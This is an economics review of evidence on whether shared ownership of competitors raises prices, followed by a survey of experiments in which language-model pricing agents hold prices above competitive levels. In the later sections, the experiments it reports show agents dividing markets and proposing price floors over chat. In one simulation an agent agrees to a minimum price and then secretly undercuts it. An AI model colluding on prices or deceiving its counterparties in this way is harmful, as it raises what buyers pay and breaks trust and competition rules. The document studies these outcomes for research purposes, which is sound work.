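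Calculating a seller's best move means taking the rival's move as given, but this assumption may fail if the two sellers are copies of the same model. Given the same information, they might make the same choice, and each might expect this. A copy that reasoned this way would compare only outcomes in which both sell equal amounts. In the quantity game, the best of these is 25 units each at the monopoly price of 50, and the copies would choose it even with a profit weight of zero. Real agents may not reason this way, but if they did, a stake in the rival would not reduce competition any further.

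## Did shared ownership soften competition between companies?

In the previous section's models, prices depend on how much weight a company is assumed to put on a rival's profit. Economists have argued for about a decade over whether companies put any weight on it in practice. Most of their evidence concerns common ownership through investment funds. Fewer studies cover competitors that own parts of each other, though stakes between AI agents would be closer to that arrangement.

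### Implied weights

The best-known figure in the debate is the average profit weight between companies in the S&P 500, which rose from about 0.2 to nearly 0.7 between 1980 and 2017. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated it from the shareholdings that large institutional investors report to the US securities regulator, with the usual assumption that control is proportional to shares. The calculation uses no data on prices, sales or management decisions, so the average would have been the same if every manager in the index had ignored the shareholders' other investments. It also covers every pair of firms in the index, including pairs that do not compete, such as a bank and a cereal maker.

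The weight depends on more than shared owners. Backus and colleagues split it into two factors:

κ = overlap × √(C of the rival / C of the firm itself)

Overlap is 0 if the two firms have no shareholder in common and 1 if investors hold both in the same proportions. C is the sum of the squared ownership shares in a firm, so it is high when a few investors own most of the firm. If the pension fund owns 10% of both Red and Blue, a founder owns the rest of Red, and thousands of small investors own the rest of Blue, the overlap is 0.11 in both directions, but Red's weight on Blue is about 0.01 and Blue's weight on Red is about 1. Such differences in concentration account for between a third and a half of the variation in the S&P 500 weights, but they matter only if the assumption about control is right.

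Some of the weights are hard to believe. A firm with a weight above 1 would value a dollar of the other firm's profit more than a dollar of its own, so it would have a reason to transfer its profits to that firm, which economists call tunnelling. Taken literally, the theory implies that more than 10% of S&P 500 firms were doing this by 2017. Backus and colleagues call such predictions "unrealistically strong" and blame the model of corporate governance behind them. Economists have to look at the prices firms charge to find out whether firms act on the weights at all.

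### Air fares

A study of US airlines set off the current argument. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, treated each domestic route as a separate market and tracked its fares as the ownership of its airlines changed. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership, a large difference in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which counts against the possibility that funds were buying into airlines whose routes were about to get busier.

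Azar and colleagues also used a takeover as a natural experiment. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were only a small part of either portfolio, so expected changes in air fares probably had little to do with the deal. The researchers combined the two portfolios as they stood in the quarter before the announcement to calculate how much the deal would increase common ownership on each route, and then compared the routes. The results suggest that common ownership as a whole made fares 10% to 12% higher. But the takeover itself raised fares by only about half a percent, so the larger figure is an extrapolation from a small change.

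Most of the criticism concerns how the study measured common ownership. Regulators measure a market's concentration with an index that adds up the squared market shares of its firms and runs to 10,000 for a monopoly. The airline study used a version that adds a term for common ownership. For each airline on a route, this term multiplies the airline's market share by each rival's share and by the weight the airline puts on that rival's profit, and adds up the results. If two airlines each carry half the passengers and put a weight of 0.5 on each other's profit, common ownership adds 2,500 points. Ederer and Tecu report that it added about 2,000 points on the average route in 2014. At the time, US guidelines presumed a merger was harmful if it added more than 200 points in an already concentrated market.

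The index is supposed to explain prices, but it also depends on them, because prices affect market shares. Suppose one of the two airlines cuts its fares and its share grows from 50% to 60%. The ownership part of the index falls from 2,500 to 2,400 points, although nobody has bought or sold a share in either company. Because fares and the index fell together, a regression could wrongly show an effect of ownership. If the airline had instead grown from 40% to 50%, the index would have risen as fares fell. The direction of the bias is therefore not obvious in advance.

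Kennedy, O'Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, reanalyzed the same airline data and found no evidence that common ownership raises fares. They ran their own price regressions and estimated a structural model. In a structural model, economists specify how customers choose and how firms set prices, then find the values of the unknowns, such as the profit weight, that best explain the data.

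Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022) tried to separate the index's two components, ownership and market shares, in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*. They built one version of the index with true market shares and made-up ownership, and another with true ownership but market shares frozen at their level in a chosen quarter. If ownership were responsible for the higher fares, only the version with true ownership should correlate with them. Instead, the version with made-up ownership had a large positive correlation with fares, while the version with true ownership had no significant one.

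*A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2022), the original authors' reply, argues that the critics' method did not really hold market shares fixed, because airlines enter and leave routes. If two airlines each have 50% of a route and one leaves, the method gives the departed airline a share of zero and leaves the other at 50%, so the shares add up to only half the market. The index then drops even if ownership stayed the same. Azar and colleagues built an alternative measure that counts only changes in profit weights between airlines present in two consecutive quarters. It had almost no correlation with market shares and was associated with higher fares. When they used it to correct the original regressions, the estimated effect of ownership grew.

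This looks like a good answer to that test, but it does not resolve the other objections, which concern who controls an airline. At least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters between 2001 and 2014, and the original study assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept full control and their full claim on its profits. Dennis and colleagues found that the correlation between ownership and fares shrank considerably when they assumed that these shareholders lost either one. It also became statistically insignificant when they assumed that investors exert control by threatening to sell their shares instead of by voting.

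Later researchers mostly stopped regressing prices on the index. Ederer and Tecu describe three structural studies of airlines. Both have taken part in the dispute, Tecu through the original airline study and Ederer through several of the studies below, but their survey also covers unfavourable results. Park and Seo (2019) found effects consistent with the original study. Azar and Ribeiro (2022) found a substantially smaller effect than the full profit weights would produce. Ruiz-Pérez (2019) found that the data fit best if airlines act on the full weights when they decide which routes to enter but ignore them when they set fares. If so, common ownership still raises fares, because fewer airlines compete on the same routes.

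A further complication is that funds own companies outside the airline industry. Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, point out that when an airline expands, air travel becomes cheaper relative to everything else, and firms in other industries gain. An investor who owns those firms as well has a reason to want cheap flights. In their model, for an industry that makes up a small part of the economy, an airline's markup as a fraction of its price is

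(1/θ) × [s + (1 − s)λ₁ − λ₂]

where s is its market share, λ₁ is its average weight on other airlines, λ₂ is its average weight on firms in other industries, and θ measures how readily customers switch to other industries' products. With s = 0.5 and θ = 3, the markup is 17% of the price if there is no common ownership. A weight of 0.4 on other airlines raises it to 23%, but adding a weight of 0.3 on everyone else brings it down to 13%.

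The airline data fit this pattern. Fares rose with common ownership inside the industry and fell with common ownership across industries. The overall effect of the three largest index-fund managers (BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street) was to lower fares, though the estimate was not statistically significant in every version. Azar and Vives quote a related point made in 2019 by Barbara Novick of BlackRock, who had an interest in the matter. She said less competition might benefit investors with concentrated holdings, but not funds that own the whole market. An AI agent whose only outside holding was a stake in its competitor would resemble the concentrated investor, with a reason to compete less and no offsetting reason to expand.

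### Cereal, deposits and generic drugs

The most careful study to find no evidence that shared ownership softened competition looked at breakfast cereal. *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-To-Eat Cereal Industry* (Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, 2021) used supermarket scanner data from six US metropolitan areas between 2007 and 2017. The four largest firms had about 85% of the market, and their ownership differed in ways that were useful for the study. The Kellogg Foundation, which does not invest across the industry, held more than 30% of Kellogg's in 2000 and just under 20% in 2017, while the Post brands belonged to three successive companies.

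Backus and colleagues first estimated how shoppers respond to prices. For each theory of how firms set prices, they then calculated the markup a firm would choose and subtracted it from the actual price to get the implied cost of making the cereal. If the theory is right, these costs should not move with things that affect only the markup, such as which competing products are on the shelf. The costs passed this test better when the researchers assumed that each firm maximised its own profit than when they assumed that it maximised the value of its shareholders' portfolios.

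They then asked whether firms might act on part of the incentive. The data ruled out 30% or more of it reaching cereal prices, but below that level the two theories predicted markups too similar to tell apart. A moderate effect is therefore still possible. A firm with a calculated weight of 0.7 could be acting on a weight of up to about 0.2. In the two-seller market of the previous section, if each seller gave the other's profit a weight of 0.2, the price would rise from 33.3 to 37.5, an increase of about 12.5%.

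The evidence from banking is split, much as it is for airlines. Azar, Raina and Schmalz found that banks with more common ownership paid lower interest on deposits, according to Ederer and Tecu, but Grundl and Gramlich found no significant correlation. The original banking study used a method similar to the airline one, so the objection about market shares applies to it too.

Common ownership may also affect whether firms compete at all. When a branded drug loses its regulatory protection, generic drug makers decide whether to enter a market that one firm had to itself. Ederer and Tecu describe a study by Newham, Seldeslachts and Banal-Estanol that found significantly fewer generic firms entered when common ownership was higher. Xie and Gerakos found that a generic company that had challenged a brand's patent was more likely to settle if the same institutions held shares in both companies.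 A settlement can keep the cheaper drug off the market, though it may only save both sides the cost of a lawsuit.

These results fit Ruiz-Pérez's finding that airlines respond to their owners' interests mainly when they choose routes. One possible reason is that a company makes few decisions about entering markets, so senior managers and large shareholders can follow each one, whereas it changes thousands of prices a week. If so, studies that look only at prices among existing competitors, like the cereal study, would miss part of the harm.

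### What it would cost if firms acted on the weights

In *A Tale of Two Networks*, Ederer and Pellegrino (2025) estimated the harm from shared ownership across the whole US economy. They combined data on who owns each listed company with a text-based measure, drawn from company documents, of how similar the companies' products are. A shared owner does little harm if two firms sell unrelated products, so the total depends on how much the firms with shared owners also sell similar products. The firms in their model compete on quantity, much like those in the previous section.

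If investors have influence in proportion to their shares, common ownership reduced total surplus (the combined gains of buyers and sellers) by 1.4% in 1995 and by 13.2% in 2021. In 2021 it raised profits by $1.1 trillion and cost consumers $2.4 trillion. Other assumptions about who influences managers give lower figures:

| Who influences the firm's decisions | Surplus lost in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Investors, in proportion to their shares | 13.2% |
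| Investors, with extra influence for large ones | about the same |
| Investors, but large diversified ones have limited attention | 10.2% |
| Only investors with at least 5% of the shares | 9.2% |
| Investors, but entrenched managers partly resist them | about 3.5% |

Ederer and Pellegrino assume that common ownership softens competition and estimate how large the damage would be. Their estimates therefore could not have been zero, and are not evidence that the softening happens. If companies in general responded to common ownership as little as cereal makers apparently do, the true cost would probably be near the bottom of the range or below it.

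### How an owner's interest could reach a manager

In 2018, Noah Phillips, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, asked researchers whether they could identify a clear mechanism of harm. An index fund does not set air fares, and the people who do may not know which funds own shares in their employer. Ederer and Tecu discuss several ways a fund's interest might still influence those decisions.

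Voting is the most visible way for shared owners to influence companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street voted against the activist investor Nelson Peltz in a contest over how to run the chemicals company DuPont. Peltz reportedly wanted faster revenue growth, which might have come at the expense of competitors that the three funds also owned shares in. But the funds could have had other reasons to vote against him, and we can't tell from the vote alone which reasons mattered. Many investors also follow the advice of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises about 70% of institutional investors on how to vote. Forsbacka (2024) found that ISS was more likely to support mergers, and to oppose performance-based pay, at companies with more common ownership.

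Large investors also talk to companies directly. BlackRock reported doing so with more than 2,500 companies in 2023. Shekita (2022) collected thirty cases in which common owners intervened in companies, including some in which they used earnings calls to urge airlines to cut capacity. These cases show that common owners sometimes intervene, but not how often, because they were chosen for having an intervention. Venture capital funds have more direct control. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that funds with stakes in several drug startups held back projects and withheld money from the startups that lagged behind.

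Competitors may also share a director. US law generally forbids this, yet in 2016, 16% of S&P 1500 companies shared at least one director with another company in the same industry category. Companies with more common ownership share directors more often. Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2024) found that a firm's prices and margins rose after it began to share a director with a competitor. A shared director can pass information between boards, so the higher prices might come from coordination rather than a change in each firm's goals.

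The best-documented route is managers' pay. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, start from the fact that a chief executive whose pay depends on the firm's performance works harder to cut costs. Lower costs lead the firm to lower its prices, which takes profit from its rivals. An investor who also owns the rivals loses part of the gain, and so has less reason to insist on pay that rewards performance than an investor who owns only that firm. The staff who set prices then respond to the firm's higher costs, and nobody below the owners needs to know who the owners are.

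In the study's data, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of common ownership was associated with a 10.5% fall in how strongly a chief executive's wealth depended on the firm's performance. The study also examined what happened when a competitor joined the S&P 500. Index funds then have to buy the competitor's shares, so the owners of a firm already in the index come to own more of its rival, while their holdings in the firm itself stay the same. After such additions, the pay of the incumbent firm's chief executive gradually became less sensitive to performance, a trend that had not been present before.

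This is good evidence that common ownership affects pay. The link from pay to prices depends more on the model. But if the model is right, it weakens the cereal result. A firm whose managers worked less hard would have higher costs and charge higher prices without taking a larger markup, and Antón and colleagues warn that tests based on markups alone could miss this. The cereal researchers calculated costs by subtracting a markup from the price, so they would have counted any slack that common owners tolerated as an ordinary cost of making cereal.

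The pay study also helps explain how common owners could soften competition by doing nothing. Many managers would rather not compete hard unless someone pushes them, because it is tiring and risky. Azar and colleagues point out that investors with concentrated holdings, such as some activist hedge funds, have successfully pushed companies to compete more aggressively. If diversified funds buy out those investors, that pressure stops. The new owners don't have to ask for higher prices, and they can approve whatever pay plan the board proposes.

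This account is hard to test, because a fund that stays passive to protect its other investments looks the same as one that stays passive because it has few staff. An index fund that owned only one airline might be just as passive. The test using additions to the S&P 500 partly separates the two explanations, because the funds' financial interest in the rival changed while their holding in the firm did not. Something similar could happen with AI agents if a developer with a stake in a rival spent less on making its agent better at winning the rival's customers, without ever telling the agent to compete less aggressively.

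### Legal cartels in Sweden

All of this concerns unilateral effects. Collusion is harder to study because researchers usually see only the cartels that authorities have caught, which may differ from those that escaped. Sweden offers a way around this problem because cartels were once legal there and firms registered them. In *Common Ownership and Collusion*, Abraham, Ederer and Marvao (2026) matched all the registered cartels with hand-collected ownership records and calculated the profit weight for each pair of firms.

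Firms with higher weights on their rivals were more likely to belong to a cartel and to join one later, and their cartels lasted longer. The weights also fell immediately after a cartel broke up, which suggests that part of the correlation may reflect the cartel's influence on ownership. Owners may have bought shares in rivals because a cartel existed or seemed likely, then sold them once it ended.

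The result also comes mainly from pairs in which the firm that puts weight on its rival's profit belongs to a cartel and the rival does not. Abraham and colleagues conclude that common ownership complements a firm's own cartel membership but substitutes for membership by the rival. This may be because the firm's owners receive part of what the rival earns, so they do not mind if it stays outside, sells more and benefits from the cartel's higher prices. Shared ownership would then make an agreement with that rival less necessary. In most of the models of tacit collusion described earlier, by contrast, all the firms in the industry hold back together and a one-sided stake often makes no difference.

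The cartels in this study were explicit agreements that their members had no need to hide. It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to illegal cartels, and even less certain how far it applies to pricing algorithms that reach high prices without any agreement.

### Competitors that own parts of each other

Evidence on direct cross-ownership is thinner. In a VoxEU article on the car industry, Huse, Ribeiro and Verboven found that fairly small cross-holdings had a large effect on calculated weights. The average weight rose until 2017 and then slipped slightly. Cross-holdings remained important when control was instead based on how often each shareholder's votes could decide the outcome. But these are implied weights, and the article does not test whether car prices responded. It also lists banking, newspapers, electricity and insurance as industries in which such links matter.

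One study looks at firms' purchases of stakes in competitors, though not at prices. Many countries have leniency programmes, which reduce or waive a cartel member's fine if it confesses. These make cartels fragile, because each member has to worry that another will report it first. Heim and colleagues (2019), cited by Backus and colleagues, found that firms responded to the introduction of such programmes by acquiring stakes in their competitors. They argue that the firms were trying to hold their collusive agreements together. If so, the firms believed that a stake in a rival makes betrayal less attractive, as models of repeated price competition suggest, though this doesn't prove that the stakes had that effect.

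Cross-ownership also ties a company's interests to its rival's profit much more directly than common ownership does, which affects how much the airline and cereal results matter for AI agents. A study of common ownership tests both whether shareholders' interests reach the people who set prices and whether a firm that cares about a rival's profit competes less. If it finds no effect, either could be the reason. An agent trained on a reward that includes part of its rival's reward would not need the first step at all.

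The null results are therefore weak evidence about an agent of that kind. They are more informative about an agent whose developer owns part of a competitor but has never mentioned it, since that agent, like an airline's pricing department, may not know the stake exists. By contrast, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) estimated that batteries in the Australian electricity market that belonged to rival firms but used the same supplier's bidding software put a weight close to one on each other's profits.

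### Where the disagreement lies

Economists on both sides of the debate accept that large funds own far more of competing companies than they did in 1980. They have also largely stopped relying on regressions of prices on an index that contains market shares, even in work that supports the common-ownership hypothesis. Studies have found evidence against the strictest version of the hypothesis, in which firms set prices as if they served their shareholders' entire portfolios. The cereal study rejected it, and Azar and Ribeiro found much weaker effects than it predicts, even in the industry with the strongest evidence for the hypothesis.

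Researchers still disagree about whether a weaker effect exists in airlines, and about how common such effects are elsewhere. Ederer and Tecu describe a study by Koch, Panayides and Thomas (2020) that compared many industries and found no robust link between common ownership and profitability, prices or other signs of weak competition, but they object that such comparisons rest on a discredited method because industries differ in too many other ways. Boller and Scott Morton (2020) avoided this problem by looking at share prices. When a company joined the S&P 500 and common ownership with its competitors rose as a result, returns on shares were unusually high, and higher where the increase was larger. This suggests that investors expected bigger profits, but not necessarily that customers went on to pay more.

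The role of index funds is especially unclear, because they account for much of the rise in common ownership but seldom tell companies what to do. The original airline study attributed higher fares to BlackRock's purchase of another large fund manager. Later work by Vives and José Azar, who also co-wrote the airline study, counts what the funds own in other industries as well, and it associates the holdings of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street with lower fares.

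## Would language-model agents act on such a stake?

A stake in a rival may not affect an AI agent's decisions, just as shareholders' interests may not influence the people who set a company's prices. Most current agents run on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text and follows written instructions. No published experiment appears to have given such agents shares in their competitors or a cut of those competitors' profits. The evidence comes from agents that had no stake and from agents that could pay one another to cooperate.

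### Four routes from a stake to a decision

A developer could include the stake in the reward used in training. If it owned 20% of a rival's business, it could score its pricing agent after each practice market on the agent's own profit plus a fifth of the rival's. The developer would need figures for the rival's profit in those markets and enough training to change the agent's behavior, and the change would have to carry over to real customers. The agent would then compete less aggressively without any information about the stake. The closest equivalent in a company is linking a manager's pay to a rival's profit, but a manager can take the pay and still prefer to beat the rival. Many businesses, however, only rent the model behind their agent and have little say in how its developer trains it.

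A principal can also write the stake into the agent's instructions, or the agent may come across it in a file or in its own notes. An agent told to "maximise our profit plus 20% of theirs" only has to follow that objective, whereas one that reads "our parent company owns 20% of them" has to decide whether the fact is relevant. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, note that most language models can follow an explicit instruction to play the best response for a given payoff formula, so stating the objective would probably work. The agent would still have to estimate how much profit its price cuts take from the rival. Yao and colleagues found that agents who did not know a rival's payoffs assumed they were like their own. An agent with a high-cost rival would therefore overestimate the profit it was taking, and would hold back more than the stake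 warranted. Even so, the stake would affect decisions more directly than it does in a company, because an agent can have the instruction in its context every time it makes one.

The third route is selection, which needs no instruction. An operator, the company that runs the agents, could try out many agents and keep copying those that raise the total value of what it owns. Suppose that, in the earlier market with two sellers and the price P = 100 − Q, the operator owns 25% of the rival, which sells 33.3 units. One candidate agent also sells 33.3 units and earns 1,111. A second candidate sells 29 units and earns 1,092, but the rival's profit rises from 1,111 to 1,256. Including its quarter of the rival's profit, the operator makes 1,389 with the first agent and 1,406 with the second, so it copies the second.

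For this to happen, the operator has to include the stake when it compares agents, the candidates have to differ in how hard they compete, and the copies have to behave like the original. The difference in the example is just over 1%, which an operator could easily miss in a noisy market. But the operator can run an agent through thousands of trial markets, which no board can do with a chief executive. Like a passive fund, it never has to ask anyone to compete less.

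*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated selection among six language models, based on each model's own payoff rather than a portfolio's. The models played games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player does better by exploiting the others. Models that scored well became more common over 1,000 steps. When the models had no way to make deals, the more cooperative ones died out, and the average payoff fell from 7% of the possible gain from cooperation to 2%. Selection can therefore change how a population of agents behaves without anyone retraining a model, and the direction of the change depends on what the operator rewards.

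Finally, the agent might control the money itself. To act on its stake, it would have to know what it owns, care about the value of its holdings, and expect to keep them long enough for a rival's losses to matter. If all of this were true, the link between ownership and conduct would be tighter than in most companies, because the owner and the manager would be the same.

A simulated vending business shows how such an agent might reason about its own profit. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business simulations, set OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol against Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. All three paid $1.50 for each bottled drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. A moderate stake in its rivals might not have stopped it. Suppose the cheapest seller wins every customer,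 and sellers with equal prices split the customers evenly. For every three customers, keeping the agreement earns Sol $0.65, and a 25% stake in each rival would add about $0.33, while undercutting earns it $1.92. Only the prospect of later retaliation, or a much larger stake, would have made the agreement worth keeping.

### Pricing agents that hold back without a stake

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on pricing by language models. Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and left itself written plans for the next period. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The baseline was the Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices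 at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. With a cost of 1 per unit, the equilibrium price was 1.47, while a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two wordings, in December 2023 and January 2024. In one, they reminded the agent not to undermine profitability. In the other, they invited it to try risky or aggressive prices and told it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both wordings led to prices above the Nash level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the wording about undercutting. They were higher with the wording about profitability, sometimes above 1.92, and profits were close to a monopolist's.

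In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the wording about profitability. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. The tendency had persisted despite two years of progress in the models. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers and others, also found it to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models.

These prices can be translated into profit weights. In this market, two firms that each put a weight of κ on the other's profit would charge

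p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − (1 + κ)q)

where q is the fraction of potential customers who buy from each firm. Fish and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from their demand formula.

| | Price | Profit weight that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 0 |
| Textbook firms with a weight of ¼ | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4, wording about undercutting | 1.69 | about 0.5 |
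| GPT-5.2, wording about profitability | 1.79 | about 0.7 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 1 |

So agents with no stake charged more than textbook firms would if they put a quarter of their weight on each other's profit. The agents may have been avoiding a price war or experimenting slowly, rather than caring about their rivals. Whatever the reason, a study of stakes would have to compare agents that have them with the same agents without them. If it used the Nash price as its baseline, it would attribute to the stake restraint that the agents show without it.

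The agents' plans to avoid price wars seem to be part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of their runs, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The effects are small, but the agents did act on what the sentences meant.

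Instructions about the timing of profit had surprising effects. When Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should weaken collusion, the average price hardly moved (1.685 against 1.689). Keppo and colleagues wrote explicit time horizons into their prompts and saw a very large effect. With one closed-source model, patient agents ended 57% above the Nash price and short-sighted ones 29% below it. A sentence about a stake might likewise have no effect or far too large a one, depending on its wording.

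Prices also depend on how the agents are deployed. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), prices came close to the monopoly level in a market modelled on the Fish experiment, but other ways of deploying the agents brought them as low as the Nash level.

High prices are also not enough to establish collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how sellers would react if one of them cheated, and that researchers had mostly inferred this from correlations between prices or from what agents wrote. An agent that prices high because it expects retaliation is responding to incentives, which a stake would change, but one that prices high out of habit might ignore a stake just as it ignores the chance to undercut.

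### Dividing markets and fixing prices

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would stay out of each other's markets. Two agents, each running a firm, chose how much of two products to sell in each of 50 rounds, without communicating or knowing when the game would end. Each firm could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. They first posted the study in October 2024 and later extended it to six models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, always pairing a model with itself. They ran GPT-4.1 five times at each combination of three randomness settings and two sets of costs.

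Many of the models divided the markets. In a typical GPT-4.1 run, each firm became the only seller of the product it made more cheaply, and buyers' surplus fell to about 73% of its level under ordinary competition. By the study's demand formula, a monopoly would have reduced it to 67%. *Institutional AI* (2026), which used the same market, reports the original result as complete or nearly complete specialisation in all 10 runs.

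Competition alone would produce some specialisation, because each firm has a cost advantage in one product. But at the Nash equilibrium the higher-cost firm would still make about 36% of the sales. GPT-4.1 also divided the markets in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, a gap too small to explain the division. Again, the agents had no stake in each other but behaved like firms with a large one. Ownership could produce the same division if each firm put a weight of at least two-thirds on the other's profit, since the higher-cost firm would then gain nothing by entering.

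Agents that can talk to each other go further. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, Lech Mazur describes eight-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, all language models, and an optional chat channel. The undated post covers 13 models, including a July 2025 version of Grok 4. The instructions told each agent to maximise its profit and suggested no particular use for the chat. Sellers proposed minimum prices, took turns at winning, and urged one another not to undercut.

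OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39% and Claude Opus 4 at 36%. These figures are harder to interpret than those of Fish or Lin because Mazur does not give the number of games or compare the prices with a competitive baseline, and because o3 was also one of the players. The instructions also described the agent as solely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have made the agent less likely to consider whether its messages were legal.

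### When agents can pay each other

The closest match to a stake is in the *CoopEval* experiments, where Tewolde and colleagues let players sign contracts. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games against one another in every combination, three times each. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Without contracts, the newer models nearly always refused to cooperate. With contracts, each player proposed payments that depended on everyone's actions, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if the players accepted it.

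With contracts, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% without them. When better-scoring models were allowed to spread, the figure rose to almost 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff. They cooperated because the contract made it worthwhile, and a stake is supposed to work the same way. In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player with a stake would need a profit weight of more than one-half to cooperate, because cooperating takes 1 point from its own score and adds 2 to the other player's.

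A contract, however, pays for particular actions, while a stake pays a share of whatever the rival earns, so the holder has to work out how its actions affect the rival's earnings. The instructions also told the models to maximise their total points, including payments, so the experiment tested whether models respond to a payment they have been told to count, not whether they would count a stake that their instructions leave out.

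Agents may also handle simple, equal arrangements better than unequal ones. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents bargained poorly when the players' positions were unequal, as they would be if only one of two competitors owned part of the other.

Yao and colleagues came at the question from the other side. They took Gemini agents that had no stake and looked for the payoff formula that best described their choices. It has three parts:

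Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σⱼ π̂ᵢⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The first term is the agent's own payoff. In the second, π̂ᵢⱼ is agent i's estimate of rival j's payoff, and θ is the weight agent i puts on that estimate, much like a profit weight. The last term penalises choosing an action x far from the others' actions, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When the agents were in similar positions, θ drifted towards 1, so they acted almost as if they had merged.

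This weight was much less stable than one that comes from ownership. It shrank as the last round approached and dropped to nearly zero as soon as a rival stopped cooperating, whereas a 25% share of a rival's profit is worth the same whether or not the rival cooperates. The result also depended heavily on the prompt, which advised the agents to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise only their current-round payoff, the agents went to the Nash equilibrium.

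### Would agents take a stake more literally than managers do?

Language-model agents might act on such a stake. A human manager is also influenced by colleagues, career concerns and a dislike of losing, and may never learn who the shareholders are. An agent has its instructions, and in these experiments a sentence or two in them often changed its prices. If a principal wrote a stake into an agent's objective, the agent might pursue it more faithfully than airline managers have served shareholders, such as BlackRock, that also own shares in rival airlines.

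However, an agent's training or assigned role may influence it more than a financial interest does. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) compared agents that had explicit payoffs with agents that also had a persona, such as a stakeholder in an environmental dispute, and found that the persona could override the payoffs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that failed to share information even though they were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing. If agents neglect an explicit shared goal, they might also neglect a 20% stake.

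Training can also make a model refuse. When Fish and colleagues asked Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, to set prices for a monopolist, it declined in two runs out of three, once explaining that its advice could take advantage of consumers. But principals can also push models toward coordination. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found that pressure from an authority figure made language-model sellers coordinate more.

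The literal reading seems stronger when the principal writes the stake into the objective, because the contract and pricing experiments both show models acting on what they are told to maximise. Neither reading has much support when an agent merely reads about the stake. Whom the agent serves also matters. A pricing agent's user is the seller, and softer competition hurts the buyers, so training the agent to serve its user would not stop it from acting on the seller's stake. An agent that advises a buyer would be working against its own user if it favoured a company that its developer partly owned, so training might well override the stake.

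### Agents that run on the same model

Copies of one model may compete softly with no stake in each other, even if neither reasons about what the other will do. Given the same text, they assign the same probability to each possible answer, so they act identically if the software always picks the most likely one. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that four copies of a small Qwen model played identically until the researchers added some randomness to its choices. Even with randomness, copies tend to start from similar prices and react similarly to events. This makes it easier to settle on a high price without talking, because each seller's habits are a good guide to its rival's.

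If this were the main cause of high prices, mixing models should lower them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with the cheapest current models from four developers. Four firms set prices for 200 periods, in 11 combinations of models with 20 runs each. Lee measured how much of the gap between Nash profit and monopoly profit the firms captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four of DeepSeek Flash 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

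Taken together, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with one firm per model fell significantly below the uniform average. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Rivals can therefore sustain high prices without sharing a model, and sharing one does not guarantee high prices. Which model a firm uses seems to matter more than whether its rivals use it too.

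Lee's mixed markets also suggest where a stake would have the most effect. Gemini opened with the highest price and kept the market price up, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. An operator that cared only about profit would have a reason to replace such an agent. If the operator also owned part of the firms that were undercutting it, it would recover some of the lost profit and have less reason to replace the agent that held prices up.

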